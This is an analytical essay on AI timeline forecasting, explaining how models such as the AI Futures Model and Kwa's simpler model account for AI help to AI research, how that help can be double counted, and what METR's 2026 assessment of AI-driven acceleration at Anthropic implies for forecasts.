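A forecaster who extends a capability trend in calendar time has to work out how much AI help the trend already includes. Some newer models avoid that step. In these models, capability depends on effective compute, and the speed of research depends on a company's human labour, AI labour and experiment compute. The same equations cover 2022 and 2030, so they account for past and future AI help in the same way.

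### A human part and an AI part

The simplest model of this kind came from a commenter on titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The commenter proposed splitting progress into a constant part from people, P, and a growing part from AI, Q. For software progress:

pace of software progress = P + Q(t)

The multiplier is then m = 1 + Q/P, which approaches 1 going back in time and never falls below it. The published AI 2027 curve had no such lower limit. As titotal noted, it reduced software progress to zero far enough into the past, leaving only progress from compute.

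The split also avoids double counting past help. Suppose software progress in 2024 ran at a pace of 1, with an m of 1.05. P is then 0.952 and Q is 0.048. Only Q grows from there, so the forecast starts from the observed pace, which already includes the past help. Setting P to 1 would count that help twice.

The repair depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that P is constant, which means that new staff and chips will always exactly offset the growing difficulty of research. The second is that the two parts add up, which implies that a company could dismiss all its researchers and keep the AI part of its progress. This is not true while people still decide what to try.

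### The growth equation

Most of the newer models replace the constant human part with an equation from the economics of growth. With A for software efficiency, as before, and R for research effort:

growth rate of A = R / A^d

R = (L × U)^α × C^ζ

L is the number of researchers, U is the labour uplift they get from AI (here measured in extra researchers), and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute. The constant d again measures how quickly research gets harder. If d is 0.65, each doubling of software efficiency cuts the growth that a given research effort produces by 36%.

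For steady growth, research effort has to rise as fast as A^d. In the long run, with continuously compounded rates:

growth rate of A = (α × growth of L + α × growth of U + ζ × growth of C) / d

This formula includes only the growth of AI help, not its level. If labour uplift doubles once and then stays constant, research effort rises by 15% when α is 0.2. Software progress speeds up by 15%, then gradually returns to its old rate as the remaining improvements get harder. Software ends up 24% more efficient than it would otherwise have been, a gain equal to about two months of progress at 3.5-fold growth a year. A forecaster who permanently multiplies the trend by 1.15 counts a new gain every year.

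The table shows the long-run effect of growing AI help, with α = 0.2, ζ = 0.7 and d = 0.65. The growth rates for staff and compute come from a model by Thomas Kwa, who expects both to slow from about 2029.

| Yearly growth in staff and compute | Yearly growth in labour uplift | Long-run yearly growth in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Staff 2x, compute 2.6x | None | 3.5x |
| Staff 2x, compute 2.6x | 2x | 4.3x |
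| Staff 1.1x, compute 2x | None | 2.2x |
| Staff 1.1x, compute 2x | 2x | 2.7x |
| Staff 1.1x, compute 2x | 4.6x | 3.5x |

While hiring and chip purchases continue at their old rates, growing AI help speeds up the trend. Once hiring and purchases slow, labour uplift has to grow 4.6-fold every year to keep software improving at 3.5x. If it only doubles each year, the trend slows even though AI help is still growing.

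### Davidson's model and GATE

Tom Davidson built this kind of feedback into his Full Takeoff Model in 2023, and Epoch AI later did the same in its GATE model. According to the AI Futures Project, both start from an estimate, based on the human brain, of the training compute needed to build AI that can do almost everything people can. They divide software and hardware research into many tasks and estimate how much effective compute has to grow for AI to go from doing 20% of the tasks to doing all of them. As AI does more tasks, software improves faster, which raises effective compute and lets AI take on further tasks.

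Davidson's model therefore includes partial automation from the start and needs no separate multiplier for early AI help. It also covers hardware research and rising spending on chips, as Davidson and Houlden note in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). GATE also models how AI's effects on the wider economy feed back into AI progress.

With the settings Davidson chose, his model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. When forecasters update the model for this, its median moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034. Calculating AI help removes one error from a forecast, but the date still depends on how fast the inputs grow and on the estimate from the brain.

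### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 keeps the feedback but uses METR's time horizons in place of the brain. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system that could replace a company's entire coding staff. With no human coders and 5% of the company's compute, it would have to be as productive as today's coders are without AI.

To estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, the forecasters converted the release dates on METR's graph into levels of effective compute. They then extended the curve until the time horizon reached the length they thought an Automated Coder would need, which was well over a century of work in Lifland's median estimate. When a company reaches the required effective compute depends on its research.

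The simulation runs in a loop. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve. People and AI systems divide the tasks, and extra work on one task makes up only slightly for a shortage on another. The model then takes roughly the square root of total coding labour, because a hundred coders working in parallel finish a job only about ten times as fast as one. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company can run. The model multiplies this number by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, to get research effort. The growth equation converts this effort into better software, which raises effective compute for the next pass.

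The S-shaped curve accounts for past AI help. The forecasters fixed one point on it using their estimate that AI was giving leading companies the equivalent of 1.8 times as many software engineers. Taking the square root makes coding 1.34 times as fast. Earlier models had less effective compute, so they automated fewer tasks, and their help falls smoothly towards zero going back in time.

In the second stage, AI systems improve at research taste until one matches the best human researcher. The forecasters call it a Superhuman AI Researcher, and it can do all of the company's AI research. The third stage covers what happens next, when the growth equation determines whether progress keeps accelerating. With Lifland's median settings, each doubling of software efficiency makes research 0.315 doublings harder but improves the AI systems' taste by only 0.248 doublings. If taste were the only thing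 improving, each doubling of the research speedup would take about 21% longer than the last:

2^(0.315 / 0.248 − 1) = 1.21

Full automation would then give a large burst of progress, but the pace could not keep rising without more compute or better coding. In 38% of the simulations, taste improves fast enough to make each doubling shorter than the last.

### Why the new model's dates were later

With median settings, the AI 2027 time-horizon model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings got shorter and in September 2028 if they did not. The new model predicted one in December 2031, 3.25 to 5 years later. The AI Futures Project divided the five-year difference roughly as follows.

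| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI help before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute limits research | 1 year |

AI help has a smaller effect in the new model because the original model did not account for research getting harder and assumed much larger speedups on the way to the superhuman coder. The faulty interpolation curve explains only half of the gap in those speedups. The rest arises because the method the forecasters had intended to use was also more optimistic than the new model.

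The list doesn't include the double counting of 2024's AI help, an error that moved the earlier 60-month example by about a month. The largest correction, about two of the five years, came from working out how much AI help would speed up research in the years ahead. When titotal reran the second AI 2027 model without that speedup, Lifland's median moved four years later.

### Kwa's simpler model

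The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Kwa built a version with eight, which he describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He found the original hard to understand and far too sensitive to time horizons. Changing only the parameter for how quickly doublings get easier could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

Kwa put software efficiency directly into the growth equation and left out time horizons. The share of research tasks that AI can do, f, follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and Amdahl's law gives a labour uplift of 1/(1 − f). To be conservative, he also assumed that AI never automates all of the work, that work on one task cannot replace work on another, and that there is no superexponential growth.

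Kwa assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026 and that AI was then doing 25% to 50% of the work, which gives a labour uplift of 1.33 to 2. The model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. The result depends mainly on how fast research gets harder and on how much additional effective compute it takes to automate further tasks. He describes his inputs as educated guesses.

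The fivefold growth already includes the help researchers had in January 2026, so only a later rise in uplift can speed research up.

The next table compares five ways of forecasting 99% automation from the same starting point. It uses the growth equation settings from the earlier table and an f of 37.5% in January 2026. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes a 17-fold rise in effective compute, which is the middle of Kwa's range.

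| Method | Date of 99% automation |
|---|---|
| Extend the January 2026 pace | Autumn 2031 |
| Extend it and add the full speedup from AI | Spring 2030 |
| Extend it and add only the speedup since January 2026 | Mid-2030 |
| Growth equation, labour uplift keeps growing | Early 2033 |
| Growth equation, labour uplift stays at its January 2026 level | Autumn 2033 |

Counting the January 2026 help twice makes the forecast about three and a half months too early. Replacing the constant pace with the growth equation makes the date more than two and a half years later, because research gets harder and hiring and chip purchases slow down. AI help appears to save a year and a half when the forecaster adds it to the trend, but only about eight months in the growth equation. With these settings, progress falls below its January 2026 pace even though AI help grows.

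### Testing the models against past uplift

A backcast could show whether such models calculate AI help correctly, but Kwa thinks there is too little history for one. AI automated hardly any research before 2025, so a model could fit the earlier years perfectly and still be wrong about automation.

One of the AI Futures forecasters told Kwa that his model seemed to assign an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040, and doubted that uplift measurements would narrow the range of dates much. Kwa agreed that he was less certain than the model's forecast implied, but argued that the rise in uplift since 2025 was already evidence against very late dates.

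Kwa's argument used the AI Futures Model's estimate of present uplift, which he took to be 1.6. By Amdahl's law, AI was then doing 37.5% of the work at the start of 2026. If it had done at most 20% a year earlier, the ratio of automated to remaining work would have risen 2.4-fold, from 0.25 to 0.6. At that rate, AI would be doing 95% of the work around the start of 2030. Kwa tied automation to effective compute, which may not keep growing as fast, and concluded only that full coding automation should arrive before about 2045.

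The forecaster answered that the 1.6 was out of date and should have been 1.8. With that figure, the ratio rises 3.2-fold in a year and AI reaches 95% after 2.7 years. Changing one guess by 0.2 brings the date forward by more than a year. This supports the forecaster's main objection, that nobody yet knew how large uplift was or what curve it followed. The two agreed that by the end of 2026 uplift could plausibly be a better basis for forecasts than time horizons.

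Later evidence suggests that uplift has grown faster than Kwa's model implied. With the settings in the table, the model's uplift reaches about 1.9 in mid-2026, measured in extra researchers. In July, Kwa estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic. He measured this as a gain in speed, so the figure would be larger in extra researchers. The comparison is loose because colleagues at METR dispute the estimate and it covers only one company.

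### How double counting can survive

A model can calculate AI help correctly and still use a curve fitted to calendar data. The AI Futures Model did this until August 2026, because it left AI's contribution out of past growth in effective compute. Suppose the time horizon doubled six times while effective compute, calculated that way, rose 100-fold, which gives three doublings per tenfold rise. If m averaged 1.2 and software made up half of progress, the true rise was 158-fold, which gives only 2.7 doublings per tenfold rise. An Automated Coder 18 doublings away would then need 6.6 tenfold rises in effective compute instead of the model's 6.

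The same shortcut can create a false superexponential trend. If m rises from 1 to 1.5 during the period, effective compute is growing 25% faster by the end than the forecaster assumes. The time horizon then seems to gain 3.75 doublings for each tenfold rise in the forecaster's estimate of effective compute, up from three, even if the true relationship never changed. A forecaster who extends this apparent acceleration has already included growing AI help, and the model then calculates that help again.

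Kokotajlo's results depend heavily on this term. When he switched from superexponential to steady growth and left his other settings alone, his forecast date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. Steady growth at the recent pace of about one doubling every four months gave 2030. But if AI help caused part of the recent speedup, the 2030 forecast counts that part twice. Kokotajlo thought a rapid increase in one kind of training was a more likely cause. He also doubted that the speedup was superexponential growth, because progress had quickened on other benchmarks where nobody expects such growth.

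Past AI help can also distort the estimate of how fast research gets harder. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares the rate of software progress with the growth in research effort, which it measures by the number of human researchers. The comparison suggests that software improves fast enough for AI research to accelerate itself. But that count leaves out the work AI did. Suppose software efficiency doubled twice while the number of researchers doubled once, and AI raised each researcher's output by 20% over the same period. Effort then rose 2.4-fold, and each doubling of effort brought about 1.6 doublings of efficiency instead of two. The error is small in data from before 2024 and will grow as forecasters add later years.

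### The 2026 updates

In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would rather extend a trend in coding uplift than one in time horizons if the data existed. The August 2026 update of the AI Futures Model gave uplift and company revenue a larger role and moved the forecast dates slightly earlier. The AI Futures Project said it had become somewhat more confident in its forecasts.

A much larger change followed on 10 November, when the AI Futures Project published an update saying it expected the "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). The biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lifland's summary of it, Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and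 perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Mowshowitz agreed that dates should move earlier but still put the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50%.

In a model that calculates AI help, these figures are evidence about the present value of m. A forecaster could instead take the doubled pace as a new baseline. If AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without that extra help would run at 1.2 times the historical rate. Treating the doubled pace as free of AI help would then make the baseline 67% too fast, even before the forecaster added any future speedup.

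### A check for any forecast

A reader can test a forecast for double counting with a few questions:

1. Did the forecaster fit the trend to dates or to effective compute? A trend fitted to dates includes whatever help researchers had in those years. One fitted to effective compute is safe only if the forecaster counted AI's contribution to past software progress.
2. What does the speedup compare? If it compares research with AI to research without AI, the forecaster has to divide it by the average multiplier during the years of the trend.
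3. Does research get harder in the forecast, and can the growth of staff and compute slow down? If not, the forecast probably exaggerates how much time AI help will save.
4. What is the evidence for any superexponential term? If it is a recent bend in the trend, the forecaster cannot also use the whole bend as evidence of AI help.
5. What happens to the date if AI help stays at today's level? The difference is the time that the forecast expects further AI help to save. Running the same model backwards should bring m down towards 1 and never below it, unless AI tools really did slow researchers down.

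## Whether capability trends sped up after 2024, and whether AI help was the cause

The slope version of the objection applies only if the baseline trend sped up and AI help caused part of the speedup. METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index both began to rise faster in 2024, and Anthropic's internal data show a further speedup since late 2025. AI help can explain very little of the 2024 speedup but perhaps most of the later one.

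### How much faster the trends became

METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* noted that its seven-month doubling time might have shortened in 2024. METR (2026) released a revised task suite in January, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170 and more than twice as many that take people at least eight hours. METR's estimate of the doubling time then depended heavily on which models it included and which suite it used.

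| Models included | Doubling time in days, old suite | Doubling time in days, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

On the old suite, the confidence interval for the doubling time of models since 2023 was 129 to 211 days. That range included the doubling time for the full record, so there was no clear sign of a speedup. On the new suite, the interval is 107 to 161 days, which excludes the full-record doubling time. Most of the models were the same on both suites. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR considers the new suite better overall but thinks its tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

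The full record on the new suite also includes scores from the old one, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. If the new tasks are harder for weak models in general, those three scores are too high compared with GPT-4's. Early progress then looks too slow, and the bend after it looks too sharp.

A further METR correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, but barely changed the trend. Poleg, in *Old/New*, cites a later METR fit with a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days for the full record. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement has since become harder. The newest models can do most of the suite, and METR timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

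The ECI, which does not depend on task lengths, sped up more than METR's time horizon did. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, which is roughly 90% faster. By the same kind of analysis, METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. The ECI has stayed close to its new rate, which Epoch AI estimates at 14 points a year with data up to September 2026.

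The size of the ECI's bend is less certain than its existence. Epoch AI's scores go back to December 2021, and it warns that those from before 2023, which cover almost half of the slow period, are very uncertain. *General capability*, an essay on the problems of measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain as a rise from 85 to 100. Modelling assumptions set the size of a point on the ECI too. The essay also argues that benchmarks depend partly on the models they test. If people write new benchmarks for whatever AI is starting to do well, scores can rise faster without a matching change in general ability.

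In a separate analysis of progress since 2023, Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speedup in three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks.

### The multiplier that AI help would have needed

If AI help caused an entire speedup, starting from almost none, the earlier formula for an even split between software and compute, (1 + m)/2, gives the multiplier it must have reached:

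m = 2 × (new pace / old pace) − 1

The last column converts m into labour uplift with Greenblatt's power of 0.55.

| Change in the trend | New pace / old pace | m needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon after October 2024 (Epoch AI) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Doubling time from 7 months to 4 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| ECI after April 2024 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| Time horizon since 2024 against the full record, new suite | 2.2 | 3.4 | 9.4 |

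Forecasters put m, the factor by which AI help speeds up software research, at 1.03 to 1.08 during 2024 and at about 1.09 in early 2025. If software and compute contribute equally to progress, an m of 1.09 makes overall progress 4.5% faster, which is a twentieth of the 90% rise in the ECI's slope. Even if better methods were responsible for all progress, m would have had to reach 1.9 to explain that rise.

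The timing also counts against AI help as the cause. AI research companies' public code showed no trace of AI authorship in the first quarter of 2024, and Anthropic's staff began using coding agents only in 2025. If AI help were the cause, researchers in early 2024 would have needed to get six times as much done using chatbots that wrote short pieces of code.

AI did contribute to the 2024 speedup in another way, by generating some of the text that the new models were trained on. These gains belong in the baseline, because Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of m excludes AI-generated training data.

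With AI help responsible for a twentieth of the increase, the slope correction described earlier is small. A forecaster who extends the ECI's trend since April 2024 and then adds the full effect of AI help starts from a baseline that is about 2% too fast.

### What else changed in 2024

Epoch AI notes that the speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It also coincided with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. The two developments are closely related because companies use reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

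To test this explanation, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to each measure and checked how well the curves predicted results left out of the fit. Across the three measures that sped up, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

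A forecaster should not treat the jump as part of the continuing trend. At 15 points a year, the ECI rises 30 points in two years, compared with 16 at the old rate. If, for example, 6 of the 14 extra points came from a single jump, the underlying rate would be 12 points a year, and extending the 15-point rate for another four years would overshoot by 12 points. Epoch AI's method for dating a speedup looks for a single break in the trend, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cautions that real accelerations may be more gradual.

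The faster slope may not last. Companies that start with a small amount of reinforcement learning can expand it much faster than their total supply of chips. Raising its share of training compute from 1% to 50% gives 50 times as much reinforcement learning with no new chips. Once the share is large, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute. Before this effect was clear in the data, the forecasters in METR's 2025 survey thought improvements made after a model's initial training were the part of progress most likely to accelerate rapidly. They considered a large speedup in physical compute unlikely.

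Higher spending on training cannot by itself account for the speedup. If compute contributes half of progress, its growth rate would have had to rise 2.8-fold, the same factor as software's, to make the ECI rise 90% faster. Compute that had been tripling every year would have had to start growing about 22-fold a year.

About a third of the apparent speedup in time horizons comes from a change in the task suite. Horizons since 2024 grew 1.8 times as fast as over the full record on the old suite, and 2.2 times as fast on the new one. The change of tasks does not explain the ECI's speedup, so reasoning models and reinforcement learning remain the most likely causes of most of the 2024 speedup.

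### A second speedup at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data. In its November assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

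The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period comes after the 2024 speedup, so this is a further increase. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post that replots the data, gives the new rate as 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives 15 points a year for the earlier period, the same as the ECI's rate after April 2024.

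The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Scores for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's speedup, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

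Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more cautions from METR. The index may overstate real improvement because its tasks are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot resolve these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Part of the increase could also be another jump. In early 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a class of models larger than its Opus models. dprkay found that the data fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump alone would not fit, because the later unreleased models kept improving faster than the old trend.

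METR was confident that the speedup did not come from faster growth in training compute. It attributed most of the current speedup, perhaps 80%, to AI, but thought that other causes played a large part in late 2025. These are judgments based on interviews, surveys and the redacted data. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the size of the speedup surprised METR's team (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

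If AI caused 80% of a doubling, AI help alone made progress 1.8 times as fast as in the earlier period. With an m of 1.1 in that period, the current value would be:

m = 1.8 × (1 + 1.1) − 1 = 2.8

That corresponds to a labour uplift of about 6.4, compared with Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026. With the 1.4 for all developers and the same 80%, m is 1.8 and the uplift is 2.8, close to Kwa's figure. Kwa counted only the help from coding agents, and the models that Anthropic's researchers used had improved by October. But the gap between 6.4 and 2.5 is large enough that either the true speedup was below twofold or AI was helping with much more than code.

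### More chips for experiments

Karthik Tadepalli proposed another explanation for part of the gap. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but research also needs compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, since extra ideas are worth little if nobody can test them. He uses Greenblatt's formula in full:

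software progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI doubles research labour and the company also doubles research compute. Software progress doubles, but labour alone would have raised it by a factor of only 1.46 (2^0.55). Measured in doublings, labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%. If the same split applies to the part of the speedup that METR attributed to AI, AI's share of the total drops from 80% to 44%. Tadepalli's own estimate is also below half.

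Whether the extra compute counts as AI help depends on the question. If better AI tools led the company to buy more chips, AI was one cause of the purchase. But m compares two companies with the same compute, so a forecaster who uses m has to leave this contribution out. Otherwise the forecaster assumes that every later gain in labour will bring a matching increase in chips, even though chip supply may not keep up.

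A forecaster who extends the recent pace counts AI's contribution twice, by an amount that depends on the share of the speedup attributed to AI. If AI caused 80% of a twofold speedup, the baseline is 67% too fast, as calculated earlier. If AI caused 44%, the baseline is 28% too fast. If the true speedup was 1.4-fold, these errors fall to 30% and 14%.

### Rising uplift and a steady public trend

Anthropic's internal data do not establish what happened across the industry. Between early 2025 and September 2026, people reported steadily larger gains from AI, yet the best public ECI scores kept rising at about the same rate. Mowshowitz acknowledges that Anthropic's public models alone support a similar picture, with a jump at Mythos but no change in the rate of progress.

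Moderate AI help would hardly have shown in the index by then, so the puzzle is smaller than it appears. If m had risen evenly from 1.1 to 1.5 over those 18 months, the ECI's rate would have climbed from 15 points a year to about 18, adding roughly 2 points in total. That is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. For example, Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro 154 points, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

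If larger claims of AI uplift were true, the effect should be visible in the capability trend. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a company with a fourfold labour uplift would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having every technical employee work four hours per hour, without tiring and without AI. That uplift gives an m of 2.1, and would have raised the ECI's rate to about 22 points a year if every leading company had sustained it. Redwood Research considered the claim very unlikely to be true.

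People may therefore have overstated the uplift. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that by October 2026, Anthropic's employees reported that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even METR's estimate of a doubling, with 80% due to AI, implies only about half the uplift the employees reported. If people did overstate the uplift, that supports the reply that past AI help was too small to matter, since m₀ would be close to 1 and the trend would contain little help to count twice.

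AI help could instead have offset the growing difficulty of research. For software progress to hold steady while m rises from 1.1 to 1.5, the pace researchers would manage without AI must fall by 27%. Companies were also adding compute. Kwa estimates that compute grew threefold a year, enough to raise research input by a factor of about 1.6 annually. Each unit of input would therefore have had to become about 65% less productive over 18 months. That is a steep fall, but the growth equation implies a similar one, of about 70%, with the settings used earlier and software efficiency growing 3.5-fold a year.

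If this is what happened, AI help is keeping the trend from slowing, and adding the future growth of that help to the trend would make forecast dates too early. METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence against this explanation, because METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no major bottleneck likely to appear within 12 months. But METR changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in this conclusion.

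A delay would also explain the steady trend. When an AI system speeds up research, the better methods it helps find go into later training runs. Those runs take months, and the resulting models are tested before release. dprkay expects a fairly long delay between a model's arrival and its effect on later models. With a six-month delay, the models public in September 2026 would reflect the help available in March, before Anthropic's code output reached eight times its old level.

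Anthropic's unreleased models fit this account. The system card for its Haiku 5.5 model reported a speedup of 1.7, and METR got 1.9 by adding newer internal models, three of which finished training between July and October. If a delay is the main reason for the steady trend, the public record reflects little of the recent AI help, and a forecaster can add most of that help to the trend without double counting. This supports the threshold reply as well as the claim that past help was small, but only for trends that end before the newest models.

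The three accounts can all be partly true, but they have different implications. If people overstated the uplift, the public trend should stay straight even as reported gains keep rising. If research is getting harder, the trend should also stay straight, but a company that lost its AI tools would fall behind it. If there is a delay, the public ECI should rise noticeably faster during 2027 as companies release models like those METR examined. The evidence from Anthropic makes a delay the most likely of the three for that company, although people there may still have overstated the uplift considerably.

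### Anthropic's test for a doubling caused by AI

Anthropic's safety policy requires it to distinguish a speedup caused by AI from one with other causes. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, the company said it was well short of a "sustained, AI-attributable doubling of the overall pace" of its progress, and that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgment.

The wording excludes gains from hiring or from chips bought for other reasons, and "sustained" excludes a single jump. But it doesn't specify what the overall pace includes. Kwa interprets it as the speed of research, which would double at a labour uplift of about 3.5. If it also includes the contribution of growing training compute, which AI help doesn't speed up, research must become three times as fast (m = 3) for the total to double, which requires an uplift of about 7.4. A company whose researchers were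 five times as productive would therefore have passed the threshold on the first interpretation but not on the second.

METR has repeatedly disputed Anthropic's evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued, partly on the basis of a staff survey, that the risk was low. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

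In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though Anthropic also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

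METR's November estimates are too rough to settle the matter. A twofold speedup with 80% of the gain due to AI means a factor of 1.8 from AI alone, just short of a doubling. With the same 80% share, the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, give factors of 1.24 and 2.6 from AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

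A company can't apply the test by watching only its capability trend. If research gets harder as AI help grows, m could pass 3 while the trend stays straight. Other causes could also double the slope with m close to 1, as they nearly did in 2024. To separate the effect of AI help from these other causes, a company needs records of its researchers, experiment compute and methods as well as its benchmark scores.

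### What the wrong slope does to a forecast

In the 60-month example, the distance to the target can be treated as 15 doublings of the time horizon at four months each. At the older pace of seven months, the same 15 doublings take 105 months. The table combines each pace with two starting values for m. An m of 1.1 fits the estimates from early 2025, while AI help would have needed an m of 2.5 to shorten the doubling time from seven months to four. In every row, m rises to 8.5 at the target along the curve Lifland had intended.

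| Baseline doubling time | m now | Wait in months | Treatment of the speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.1 | 39.0 | Other causes produced it and will last |
| 7 months | 2.5 | 39.9 | AI help produced all of it |
| 4 months | 2.5 | 22.8 | Counted twice |
| 7 months | 1.1 | 68.3 | Left out |

The two consistent forecasts, one with the speedup in the baseline and the other with it in m, differ by less than a month. Both start from nearly the same current pace, though the close match is partly coincidence, since the two paths later diverge. Counting the speedup in both places makes the forecast 17 months too early, and leaving it out of both makes it more than two years too late.

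For the 2024 speedup, the evidence supports the first row if the new pace lasts. If reinforcement learning raised the pace only temporarily and the baseline returns to seven-month doublings halfway to the target, the wait is 49.0 months instead of 39.0. The first half still takes 25.7 months, but the second takes 23.3 instead of 13.3. AI help doesn't cause this ten-month difference, and correcting for double counting would not reveal it.
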